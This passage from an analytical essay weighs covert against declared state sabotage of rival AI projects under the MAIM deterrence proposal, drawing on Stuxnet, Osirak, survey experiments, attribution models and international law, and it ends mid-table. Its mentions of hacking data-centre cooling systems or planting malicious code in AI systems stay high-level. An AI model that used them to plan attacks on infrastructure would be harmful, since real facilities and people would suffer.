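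The leaks may have made it harder for Iran to stay vague in 2021 than in 2020, as Carson would predict. But other things had also changed. Assassins had killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020, and parliament had then ordered more enrichment. Talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement had just opened in Vienna, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent gave Iran leverage in them.

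If Rouhani meant what he said, the sabotage did its sponsors more harm than good. Iran's missing stockpile of highly enriched uranium came from the enrichment it started that week. An AI developer could likewise respond to sabotage by speeding up. Its government might give it more chips, move the work to secret sites or let it skip safety tests. These steps could leave the attacker worse off than a cyberattack on its banks would, even though they wouldn't look like retaliation.

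### What experiments have found

Real cases can't show what would have happened if the attacker had behaved differently, so researchers have turned to experiments. Some of the best known vary the means of attack rather than its secrecy. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that the American public was less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023). Schneider had outlined what appears to be the same experiment in a presentation published by NSI (2018), a research firm. The experiment in the presentation had nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, each pairing a means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with an effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

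This result suggests that hacking a data centre's cooling system would provoke less anger than bombing it. It doesn't show whether denying either attack would help, because the nine versions didn't vary whether the attacker denied responsibility.

Hedgecock and Sukin ran a survey experiment that varied how sure the victim's government was about the culprit and how long it took to name one. These factors affected support for retaliation more than the amount of damage did. The accused country never replied in the scenarios, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a denial.

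Three later experiments with the American public directly tested the effect of denial. In the main one, 954 people read a fictional news report in which warships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and independent observers identified the warships as Iranian. Some read that Iran claimed responsibility, and others read that Iran denied it. The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for air strikes fell by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent.

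The denial worked partly because it made people less sure that Iran was guilty, and partly because they thought doing nothing would hurt America's reputation less. When the researchers replaced Iran with Qatar, a friendlier country, the effect was about 50% larger. But when they added satellite pictures, foreign intelligence and press investigations that all pointed to Iran, the effect fell to less than a quarter of its original size and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A separate experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between a Russian admission and a Russian denial.

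A state that sabotaged a leading AI project would probably be in the weaker position, because it would be one of very few suspects. A handful of Chinese or American officials would decide how to respond, whereas these experiments asked ordinary Americans about Russia or much weaker countries.

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports a survey of cadets at the US Military Academy, who are future officers. The survey compared their responses to cyber and proxy attacks, which a government can easily disown, with their responses to attacks that it can't. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate after the deniable attacks, but they chose milder responses.

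These findings are compatible because Sukin and Hedgecock measure escalation relative to the original attack. Suppose a hack rates two on a ten-point scale of severity and a missile strike rates eight. Responding to the hack at level four is escalation and responding to the missile strike at level seven is not, even though the second response is far more violent. Iran's behaviour after Stuxnet looks much like this. The cadet study also used cyber and proxy attacks as its examples of deniable attacks, so some of the effect may come from the method rather than the secrecy.

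### Multiplying the chances

For the real attacker to suffer retaliation, the victim must notice the attack, blame the right country and decide to respond. The chance of retaliation is the product of the chances of these three steps, each one assuming the step before it. With invented numbers:

| | Notices | Blames the right country | Responds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclaimed sabotage** | 60% | 70% | 30% | 12.6% |
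| **Declared strike** | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Here the saboteur faces about a quarter of the risk of retaliation that an open attacker does. Concealment accounts for more of this reduction than restraint does. If the victim were certain to notice the sabotage and identify the saboteur, the chance of retaliation would rise to 30 per cent.

But sabotage small enough to escape notice also causes less delay. Suppose that each covert operation delays the project by 10 days and a declared strike delays it by 60. The saboteur needs six operations to match the strike. If each carries an independent 12.6 per cent risk of retaliation, the chance of at least one retaliation is 1 − (1 − 0.126)⁶, or about 55 per cent. Sabotage is then no longer less likely than the strike to provoke retaliation, although the retaliation might still be milder.

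The historical record can't show how often covert operations provoke retaliation, because outsiders mostly know about the ones that somebody exposed. When a victim never notices an operation, it doesn't retaliate and the case leaves no public trace, so the known cases probably make covert action look riskier than it is. Fast16, which falsified weapons simulations, escaped public notice for about 20 years. On the other hand, some retaliation is secret too. In the roundtable on Carson's book, Dan Reiter warns that governments conceal or destroy records of secret operations, and that the evidence is probably thinnest for recent and small ones.

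### Blaming the wrong country

The calculation leaves out retaliation against an innocent country. If the victim in the example has a 10 per cent chance of blaming the wrong country, and is just as ready to act on that belief, it will retaliate against the wrong country about 2 per cent of the time, which is a small chance of a very bad outcome. Hackers can also plant false clues, and a third country might sabotage a Chinese project in the hope that China would blame the United States. There is some experimental evidence that anger makes victims more confident about who is responsible than outsiders with the same information.

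A government can also retaliate for an attack that never happened, because training runs often go wrong and engineers can mistake a fault for sabotage. Suppose that a project has 20 serious faults a year, that its engineers mistake 2 per cent of them for sabotage, and that their government retaliates for 30 per cent of the attacks it believes happened. The chance of at least one retaliation for an imaginary attack is then about 11 per cent a year, nearly as high as the risk from one real operation. Governments would be prone to this mistake under MAIM because they would all have reason to suspect sabotage. Declared enforcement has an advantage here, because a state that always admits its attacks can more credibly deny causing an accident.

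The calculation also leaves out sudden exposure. The 30 per cent chance of a response assumes that the victim's leaders can keep the matter quiet. If a newspaper reveals the operation the following week, the public learns both that a foreign power attacked and that its own government hid it. If exposure doubles the chance of a response to 60 per cent, and 40 per cent of correctly attributed operations become public, the overall risk rises from 12.6 to about 18 per cent. Timing probably matters too. The United States waited more than seven months to disclose the al-Kibar strike, until it thought the danger had passed.

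### When both sides are in a hurry

Carson's mechanism needs time, because leaders have to investigate, work out what the attacker meant and let tempers cool. War on the Rocks points out that it is hard to identify a cyberattacker quickly and confidently enough to justify a response. If AI were greatly speeding up research, the victim's leaders might feel unable to wait months for an investigation and might well act on a guess.

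A government that discovered sabotage would have to guess its purpose. To slow an AI project, a saboteur might break into a power station's controls, a cloud company's network or a chip factory. An enemy preparing for war would want to get into the same places. Engineers who found the intrusion could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to delay a training run or to black out a city on the first day of a conflict, and if the armed forces used the same data centre, the intruder might want both. Secrecy makes this worse, because the saboteur can't explain its purpose without admitting what it did.

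The victim may also suspect that its rival is sabotaging it to win the race. Schuessler's objection would then apply fully, and it is probably the most serious problem with extending Carson's theory to AI.

Some evidence suggests that fear of hidden intrusions is less dangerous than it might seem. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were too confident in their ability to hack the enemy. These results are reassuring about nuclear war, but the game didn't test whether a country would respond to sabotage of its AI industry with force short of nuclear weapons.

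### Whether open action can set clearer limits

A state that declares an attack can say what it hit, why, and what it will leave alone. *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) recounts Israel's letter to the United Nations Security Council after it bombed the Osirak reactor. Israel wrote that the reactor would soon have started up, that bombing it after that could have spread radioactive fallout, and that it had attacked on a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away. An attacker that openly destroyed an AI data centre could promise to spare the power grid and to stop if the owner accepted inspections.

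Declared force can stay limited, as it did when Iran gave warning before its missile attack on Al Udeid in June 2025. But this requires the attacker to keep its promises and the victim to believe them. After the second round of attacks in February 2026, Iran had little reason to trust assurances that the attackers' aims were limited. Citizens of the targeted country also know exactly whom to be angry with when the attacker explains itself publicly, and secrecy is supposed to avoid the resulting pressure to retaliate.

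An attacker could instead stay silent in public and explain itself to the victim in private. It could then no longer deny responsibility to the victim's leaders, though they would probably have guessed anyway, and the message might leak. But the leaders would be less likely to mistake the sabotage for the start of a war or blame another country. Israel did something close to this after striking Syria's reactor at al-Kibar. In October 2007 Olmert explained the strike to Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, who was in touch with Assad, and asked him to find out whether Syria wanted peace talks. Indirect talks began the following February, and according to the Israelis, nobody mentioned the reactor during them.

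## Whether sabotage that nobody admits can deter

A saboteur can stop an AI project without deterring anyone, because a threat changes people's plans only if they know about it. A state that wants to deter its rivals has to warn them in advance, though it can still deny each attack. Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about whether such warnings would work. That depends largely on how likely sabotage is to stop a project for good, and on whether a state that gives up its project can expect its rivals to leave it alone.

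### What a threat has to convey

To deter a government from starting a dangerous AI project, a threat has to convey which act will trigger a response, who will respond, and that the government will be safe if it holds back. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

Sabotage without any message gives the target little indication of what it must do to avoid further attacks. If engineers discover that somebody has tampered with a training run, their government can probably guess the culprit. But it can't easily tell whether the saboteur objected to the size of the model, to the use of AI to do AI research, or to the country being ahead at all. It also can't tell whether ending the offending work would end the attacks, since a saboteur who denies responsibility can't publicly promise to stop them.

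| | Which act triggers it | Who will respond | Whether stopping brings safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage that nobody notices** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Sabotage that the victim notices, with no message** | A guess | Often a good guess | Unknown |
| **Threat in advance, attack denied** | Can be clear | Clear or a good guess | A promise that is hard to check |
| **Threat in advance, attack declared** | Can be clear | Clear | A promise that is easier to check |

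MAIM's proponents want states to make the threat in advance. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that the United States "must make clear" that any destabilising AI project by a rival will provoke retaliation. A state that makes this threat gives up much of its deniability, but it can still hide its methods and avoid admitting to any particular attack.

### Signals sent in secret

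Secret action can send a message if the right people see it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that local allies and rival powers tend to observe covert operations and draw conclusions from them. They used declassified documents to study secret Soviet and American military aid in the wars in Angola and Afghanistan, and found that both audiences treated the aid as evidence of how determined each superpower was. The aid was convincing because it used up resources the sender couldn't recover, risked a stronger response from the other side, and exposed leaders to political trouble at home.

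The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke (2017) found Carson and Yarhi-Milo's article persuasive but questioned whether secrecy might instead signal weakness. She points out that a covert operation carries costs and risks, but usually less of each than an open one. A rival might conclude that the leader wants to be able to back down if the operation comes to light. Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that this depends on the alternatives. If a leader can't realistically act in the open, rivals compare the covert operation with diplomacy or doing nothing, and it looks bold.

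O'Rourke doubts that this answer covers most cases. She counts 66 covert and six open American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Most of the covert attempts were in places like Guatemala, where American leaders could have invaded but didn't think the stakes justified it. The exceptions were operations against the Soviet Union and its allies in Eastern Europe, where American leaders ruled out open intervention for fear of a world war. Sabotage of an American or Chinese AI project would be more like those exceptions, so the victim would probably take it as a sign of determination.

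It is less clear that sabotage would show a willingness to do anything worse. O'Rourke notes that the main message in the case studies seems to be that the state was willing to intervene covertly in that dispute. Each step on the MAIM ladder, however, is supposed to show that the attacker is ready to take the next one. Carson's *Secret Wars*, as quoted in a Lawfare review, describes covert intervention as a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint". The restraint helps prevent a war, but it also gives the victim reason to think the attacker will stop short of bombing.

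O'Rourke also asks how the target would know that a covert operation is meant as a signal, when states have so many other reasons for secrecy. The other side can at least see weapons arriving in a war zone, but a saboteur who makes a failed training run look like bad luck hides the signal along with the attack. To send a signal, the saboteur has to let the victim discover the sabotage, which gives up the concealment that did most to reduce the risk of retaliation in the earlier example.

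### Why showing a weapon can ruin it

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but hasn't yet told anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem, which is that some weapons, unlike tanks, work only while they are secret.

One of their examples is the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept quiet about it because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring then told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. The same problem applies to reported American efforts to use hacking and electronic warfare to disable North Korean missiles before launch, because North Korea could fix the weaknesses if it knew what they were.

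A state with a weapon like this can hide it, in which case it deters nobody. It can announce the weapon without proof, but its rival may think it is bluffing. Or it can demonstrate the weapon and risk losing it.

Much AI sabotage depends on the target not knowing about it. A flaw in a data centre's cooling controls is useful only until the developer finds and fixes it, and a bribed technician is useful only until somebody gets suspicious. Green and Long advise hiding a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter. They think a state can reasonably reveal one if it has substitutes and its rival would be slow to respond. In their later journal article, *Conceal or Reveal*, they find that states tend to make roughly this choice.

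By this test, a state should hide its best way into a rival's computers, because the rival could close it with a software update. It could reveal missiles that can reach the rival's data centres, since a software update can't protect a large building. Ukraine hit two more Yandex data centres within three days of hitting the first, even though Yandex by then knew what to expect. The weapons that are easiest to use secretly are therefore often the worst for making threats.

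A state can partly escape this problem by revealing what a weapon does and hiding how it works, an approach Holmes (2020) recommends in a review of Green and Long's article. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were a threat while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. But the victim of a cyberattack can examine its own damaged machines, so the attack's method is harder to hide than the workings of an aircraft the victim has never had access to.

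A state can bluff about sabotage without revealing its method, because it need not have one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American AI systems or simply claim to have done so. If the developers couldn't rule it out, the American government might not trust the systems for military work. But a bluff would require China to speak up, and it would be less convincing if the developers searched and found nothing.

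Secrecy can also confuse the government making the threat. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players weren't cleared to know about secret weapons. The organisers asked them to trust that the weapons would work, and one called this "magic pixie dust". A president who threatened to sabotage a foreign AI project might know little more than those players did about whether it could be done.

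### How certain sabotage has to be

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the chance of stopping the project. Suppose that a state would gain *G* from a successful AI project and has to spend *K* on it whatever happens. Its rivals have a probability *p* of stopping the project, and if they do, they also inflict a punishment *C*. The state goes ahead if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* − *K* > 0.

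The threat therefore deters the state only if *p* is greater than (*G* − *K*)/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 100 and *K* is 10, sabotage without punishment (*C* = 0) has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Adding a punishment as large as the prize (*C* = 100) halves the threshold to 45 per cent.

This assumes that sabotage stops the project for good. If it only delays the project, the state loses a share *d* of the gain, and the threshold becomes (*G* − *K*)/(*dG* + *C*). The last column of the table uses *d* = 0.3.

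| Punishment | Threshold if sabotage stops the project | Threshold if sabotage only delays it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Never deters |
| 50 | 60% | Never deters |
| 100 | 45% | 69% |
| 200 | 30% | 39% |

With no punishment, a state certain it would be delayed would still go ahead, because it would expect to gain 70 at a cost of 10. Delay would matter more in a close race. If a few months' delay let a rival win and took away 80 per cent of the state's gain, a punishment of 100 would deter the state once the chance of sabotage passed 50 per cent. But if both sides sabotage each other and slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead and *d* may be small.

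Sabotage is harder to use as punishment when the saboteur doesn't explain it. If a rival blacks out a city and says nothing, the victim may not connect the blackout with its AI project, in which case it has no reason to change course. A silent saboteur's situation is therefore close to the case in the top row of the table, where sabotage deters only if its success is nearly certain and lasting.

In the model, *p* and *C* are the state's own estimates, which may be wrong. A state that puts the chance of sabotage at 50 per cent will go ahead even if the real chance is 95 per cent. Its rivals will probably stop the project, but they will have to use force, and perhaps use it again when the project restarts.

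The model also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If the state fears that a rival will build the dangerous AI instead and leave it worse off by 50, success is worth 150, because it also prevents that loss. The threshold rises from 90 to 93 per cent without punishment, and from 45 to 56 per cent with a punishment of 100. A rival that credibly agreed to limit its own AI project would remove this extra motive, but it would have to tell the state about that commitment, at least in private.

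### When the victim can't be sure who attacked

The victim of sabotage may also want to deter the saboteur. If it can credibly threaten to retaliate, a rival's threat of sabotage becomes harder to believe. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this contest for cyberattacks in general. If the model were applied to AI, the attackers would be the states that might sabotage a project, and the defender would be the state that owns it.

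In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which might show nothing unusual or might point to a particular attacker. The defender can miss a real attack, see an attack where there was none, or blame the wrong attacker. Iran, for example, at first missed the Stuxnet attack. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

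The defender gains *y* by retaliating against a guilty suspect and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *b*, it retaliates when *y* is greater than 1 − *b*. If the harm from retaliation is counted as 1, a potential attacker strikes when its gain is greater than how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The risk it would face even without attacking doesn't deter it.

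The model's main result is that attackers give each other cover. Suppose the defender thinks A and B are equally likely to be behind an attack, and retaliates against anyone it thinks is at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. At first it would retaliate against both, which the model allows. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the defender's suspicion of B falls to 25 per cent, and B can attack without facing retaliation. B then attacks more as well. Attackers can also create this cover deliberately. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already notorious for hacking at the time.

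Baliga and colleagues find that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, as does better detection if it doesn't make culprits harder to tell apart. But a defender can weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty. Suppose that a defender gets 100 alarms that point to one suspect, that the suspect is guilty in 70 cases, and that the defender retaliates if it is at least 60 per cent sure. Without further investigation, it retaliates every time. If it investigates and finds proof in 35 of the 70 guilty cases, the suspect is guilty in only 35 of the remaining 65, or 54 per cent, so the defender doesn't retaliate in those cases. The suspect's chance of escaping punishment for a real attack rises from zero to a half, which gives it a reason to attack more often.

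These results both help and hurt the case for using secret sabotage as a deterrent. If several countries have reason to sabotage a leading AI project, each can hide behind the others, which makes their threats more believable. But the project's owner has more trouble working out who objected to what. Carson said in an interview with E-International Relations that a state is more likely to intervene if it is confident that its rival will help to keep the intervention secret.

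Baliga and colleagues assume in their model that the defender wants to retaliate once it knows who is guilty. The model therefore leaves out the danger of retaliation, which would matter a great deal between nuclear powers. The United States or China might know who had sabotaged its data centre and still decide not to retaliate.

### Whether MAIM depends on attribution

The best-known criticism of MAIM is that it lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible in time for a response, and that the victim knows who launched it and can almost certainly strike back. AI development has no equally clear moment of danger, a rival may not notice the danger in time, and AI could make attacks harder to trace. Mutual sabotage is also unproven, and governments don't yet have a shared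 understanding of how it would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are the wrong standards. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states would disable a project before it could threaten them. If a project will probably fail, its owner has a reason not to start it, no matter who would cause the failure. So they argue that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution.

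Deterrence by denial can work even if nobody admits to the sabotage, because attribution doesn't enter the model when *C* is zero. But the sabotage then has to be nearly certain to succeed and hard to recover from. To deter with a lower chance of success, MAIM needs the threat of punishment at the top of its escalation ladder, and punishment works only if the victim knows what it is for.

Attribution also matters to how Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder is meant to work. They want states to use escalating attacks "to communicate rising discomfort", and say that if all other communication fails, early attacks will show the rival that it has crossed a line. The rival would have to recognise that it was under attack and work out who was objecting, so that it knew whom to negotiate with. Hendrycks and Khoja also call for talks, inspections and published ladders, which could supply this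 information. Their scheme therefore depends on attribution more than they admit, though much less than nuclear deterrence does.

### Red lines and what rivals can see

In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Condition | Abecassis's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because AI abilities advance broadly and can grow after training |
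| Others can monitor the red line | Doubtful, because even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do |
| The threatening state can communicate the red line clearly | Doubtful, because progress is gradual |
| The threatening state is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain, because open attacks could escalate |
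| The harm threatened outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because the prize may be world dominance |
| The threatened state weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make it either cautious or reckless |

Abecassis considers the red lines the biggest problem. Hendrycks has proposed drawing one at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and stop it. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could see more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

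Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has no precise rule for when to shoot down Russian aircraft that stray into its airspace, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

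These examples are good evidence that a vague line can deter. They are weaker evidence that sabotage nobody admits can deter, because in each case everyone knows who is making the threat. A rival that is unsure where the line is may keep well away from it, but if it also doesn't know who will attack, or whether past failures were attacks at all, it has much less information to act on. The power grid example is also hard to interpret, since rivals may have had no wish to attack the grid anyway.

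A state can only enforce a red line if it knows when a rival has crossed it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that great powers may not be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case for this concern in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are easy to count, but the counts can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American officials because it needed far less computing than comparable American models. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for spies to report it, or come from any one of many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

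Arnold worries both that a state will miss a dangerous project and that it will attack a harmless one. For example, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to do so.

Attacks on harmless projects cause needless conflict and also weaken deterrence, for the reason Baliga and colleagues give. The threat of sabotage deters a developer from racing only to the extent that racing increases its risk of being sabotaged. If rivals would sabotage 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones, racing adds 70 percentage points to the risk. If they grew nervous and sabotaged 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 50 per cent of harmless ones, racing would add only 40 points, even though they would be attacking more often.

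Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They propose inspections and other verification, which the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that rivals can't monitor until they have inspections. He may overstate the problem, since spies can learn something without inspections, and a state could threaten to attack a large data centre simply because its owner wouldn't let inspectors in. But a state that carried out this threat might well hit a harmless project.

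*Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on AI developers having moderate security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that a leading project has to be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. No one has shown that a developer could stay in this range for long, or would want to.

### Whether the threat is strong enough

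Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. In an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI project as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue the project. In the model, this is the case where *C* is zero and the state risks only the money it spends.

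Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against such a state. It would have to pay to protect its project, and might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. The first effect could be large. If protection raised *K* from 10 to 40, sabotage without punishment would deter at a success rate of 60 per cent instead of 90. But the state would buy protection only because it made sabotage less likely to succeed, so it might be better off overall.

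Protection could also make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not find the threat of missile attack credible either. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it, so the threat gives states a reason to hurry. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the attacker. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American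 domination to the risk of a nuclear response.

The point about hundreds of targets is weaker if an attacker needs to disable only the few sites that can handle the largest training runs. But such attacks would only delay the owner until it found somewhere else to train, and delay without punishment deters poorly.

Researchers at RAND would rather use deterrence by denial, which discourages saboteurs by making sabotage pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr suggests dispersing and defending it, and also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without suffering for it, whereas MAIM encourages both sides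 to strike first. Protecting AI projects conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while they stay vulnerable.

Mazarr's alternative rests on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong and one country pulls far ahead in a few months, its rivals will already have promised not to attack and allowed the target to become well protected. Hendrycks and Khoja's position is weak if progress is gradual, because MAIM would then require states to threaten war over a threshold that nobody can identify.

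Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement and concern China acting against the United States. They also depend on attacks actually taking place, so they provide little evidence of how often a threat alone would work.

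### Deterring everyone else

A state that sabotages one dangerous project may also want to discourage other countries from starting their own, but they can't learn from damage they never hear about. Suppose a government thinks its rivals have a 40 per cent chance of stopping its project and expects a punishment of 50, which makes 60 per cent the threshold for deterring it. If saboteurs secretly wreck another country's project, the government's estimate stays at 40 per cent and it goes ahead. News of the attack might raise the estimate to 70 per cent and deter the government.

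Onlookers can sometimes work out what happened. *Cover Stories* (2024) argues that foreign and domestic audiences use circumstantial evidence as well as direct proof to judge whether a state has acted covertly. Any government planning a secret enrichment plant now has good reason to think that the United States and Israel might sabotage it, but only because Stuxnet became public. That publicity also let onlookers study the code, so some may have learned to guard their computers better instead of giving up their plans.

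Declared force reaches a wider audience than covert sabotage, but it doesn't always deter them. Syria secretly built its reactor at al-Kibar despite the warning in Israel's Begin doctrine. The warning may have affected how Syria went about the project more than whether it tried.

An attack that fails in public could weaken deterrence by showing other countries that a well-prepared developer can recover. A saboteur who stays silent can hide a failure and still claim responsibility later if the attack succeeds. But onlookers who realised this would be less impressed by such claims, because they would never hear about the attacks that failed.

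## Legal justification and precedent

A state that admits to attacking a foreign AI project can argue that the attack was lawful, although most international lawyers would probably reject the argument. If the state denies the attack, it can't make that argument, but it may escape formal condemnation. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel within two weeks of its declared raid on Osirak in 1981, but has never condemned anyone for Stuxnet.

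An attack can also change what other states think they are allowed to do. Scholars disagree about whether a state weakens the rules more by breaking them secretly or by breaking them openly and offering an excuse.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. D'Alessandra (2026) gives two exceptions in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. The Security Council can authorise force, or a state can use necessary and proportionate force to defend itself or an ally against an armed attack. Article 51, which covers self-defence, requires the state to report its actions to the Council immediately. The state that used force must show that it was entitled to do so.

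Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Middle East Eye summarises three positions described by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. The strictest allows a state to use force only after someone has attacked it. A looser view also allows pre-emptive force against an imminent attack. The loosest also allows preventive force, especially against a danger to the state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider this last position "legally untenable". A state would almost always have to rely on it to justify attacking an AI project.

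The state must also have no peaceful alternative, so an open strike on a data centre would be hard to justify if the two governments were still negotiating, even if the danger were imminent.

A hostile act that falls short of force can still break the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Those matters would normally include technology policy. A state can sometimes excuse such an act as a countermeasure if the target has already wronged it and the act is meant to make the target stop. If China broke a treaty limiting AI training, for example, the United States might disable some Chinese servers until China complied.

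Countermeasures can't involve force, as Khachatryan (2026) points out in *The Best Available Self-Defense*. The injured state must also normally ask the other state to stop, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate, though it can act without notice if its rights need urgent protection. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyberattack need not always give notice, because notice could expose secret capabilities. If other governments accept this view, some hidden cyber operations could count as countermeasures, but only against a state that had broken international law first.

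### What a state gives up by denying an attack

To use any of these defences, a government must admit that it carried out the operation. A government that denies involvement can't report the operation to the Security Council as self-defence, or claim credit for giving notice, choosing a proportionate target or trying diplomacy first.

A state might be entitled to secretly disable a rival's AI system if the rival were about to launch an attack with it, since secrecy doesn't make a lawful act unlawful. But failing to report the operation to the UN Security Council could weaken a later claim of self-defence. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence for operations against Nicaragua, which included secretly mining its harbours. The judges said that failing to report to the Council could suggest that a state didn't itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

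A government gives up less by staying silent about a covert operation than by denying it. If a newspaper exposes the operation, a government that stayed silent can still admit to it and give its legal reasons without having to explain a lie.

### How lawyers classed Stuxnet

In 2009, after cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn asked a group of experts how existing law applied to such operations (Schmitt, *Cyber Symposium*, Lieber Institute). The group published the first *Tallinn Manual* in 2013. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts all considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack.

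The difference between a use of force and an armed attack matters because only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. If Stuxnet was a use of force but not an armed attack, Iran suffered a serious wrong but had no right to respond with force. Some governments reject this distinction and think any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

The manual is not legally binding, and Schmitt himself said, "States make law, not scholars." James Lewis of CSIS told the newspaper that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice" and that a cyberattack would generally not be an act of force. As evidence, he noted that NATO had not invoked its collective defence clause when hackers disrupted Estonian banks and government websites in 2007. That is weak evidence about Stuxnet, because the Estonian attacks overloaded computer networks, while Stuxnet physically broke machines.

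Governments did little to settle whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, and none is publicly known to have called it one. Iran played down the damage. Calling Stuxnet an armed attack might have won Iran sympathy, but it would have had to describe how badly foreigners had penetrated its nuclear programme, and its public might then have expected a military response.

The experts' approach gives a rough idea of how lawyers might class attacks on an AI project, though no court has ruled on one.

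| Action | Probable classification | Main doubt |
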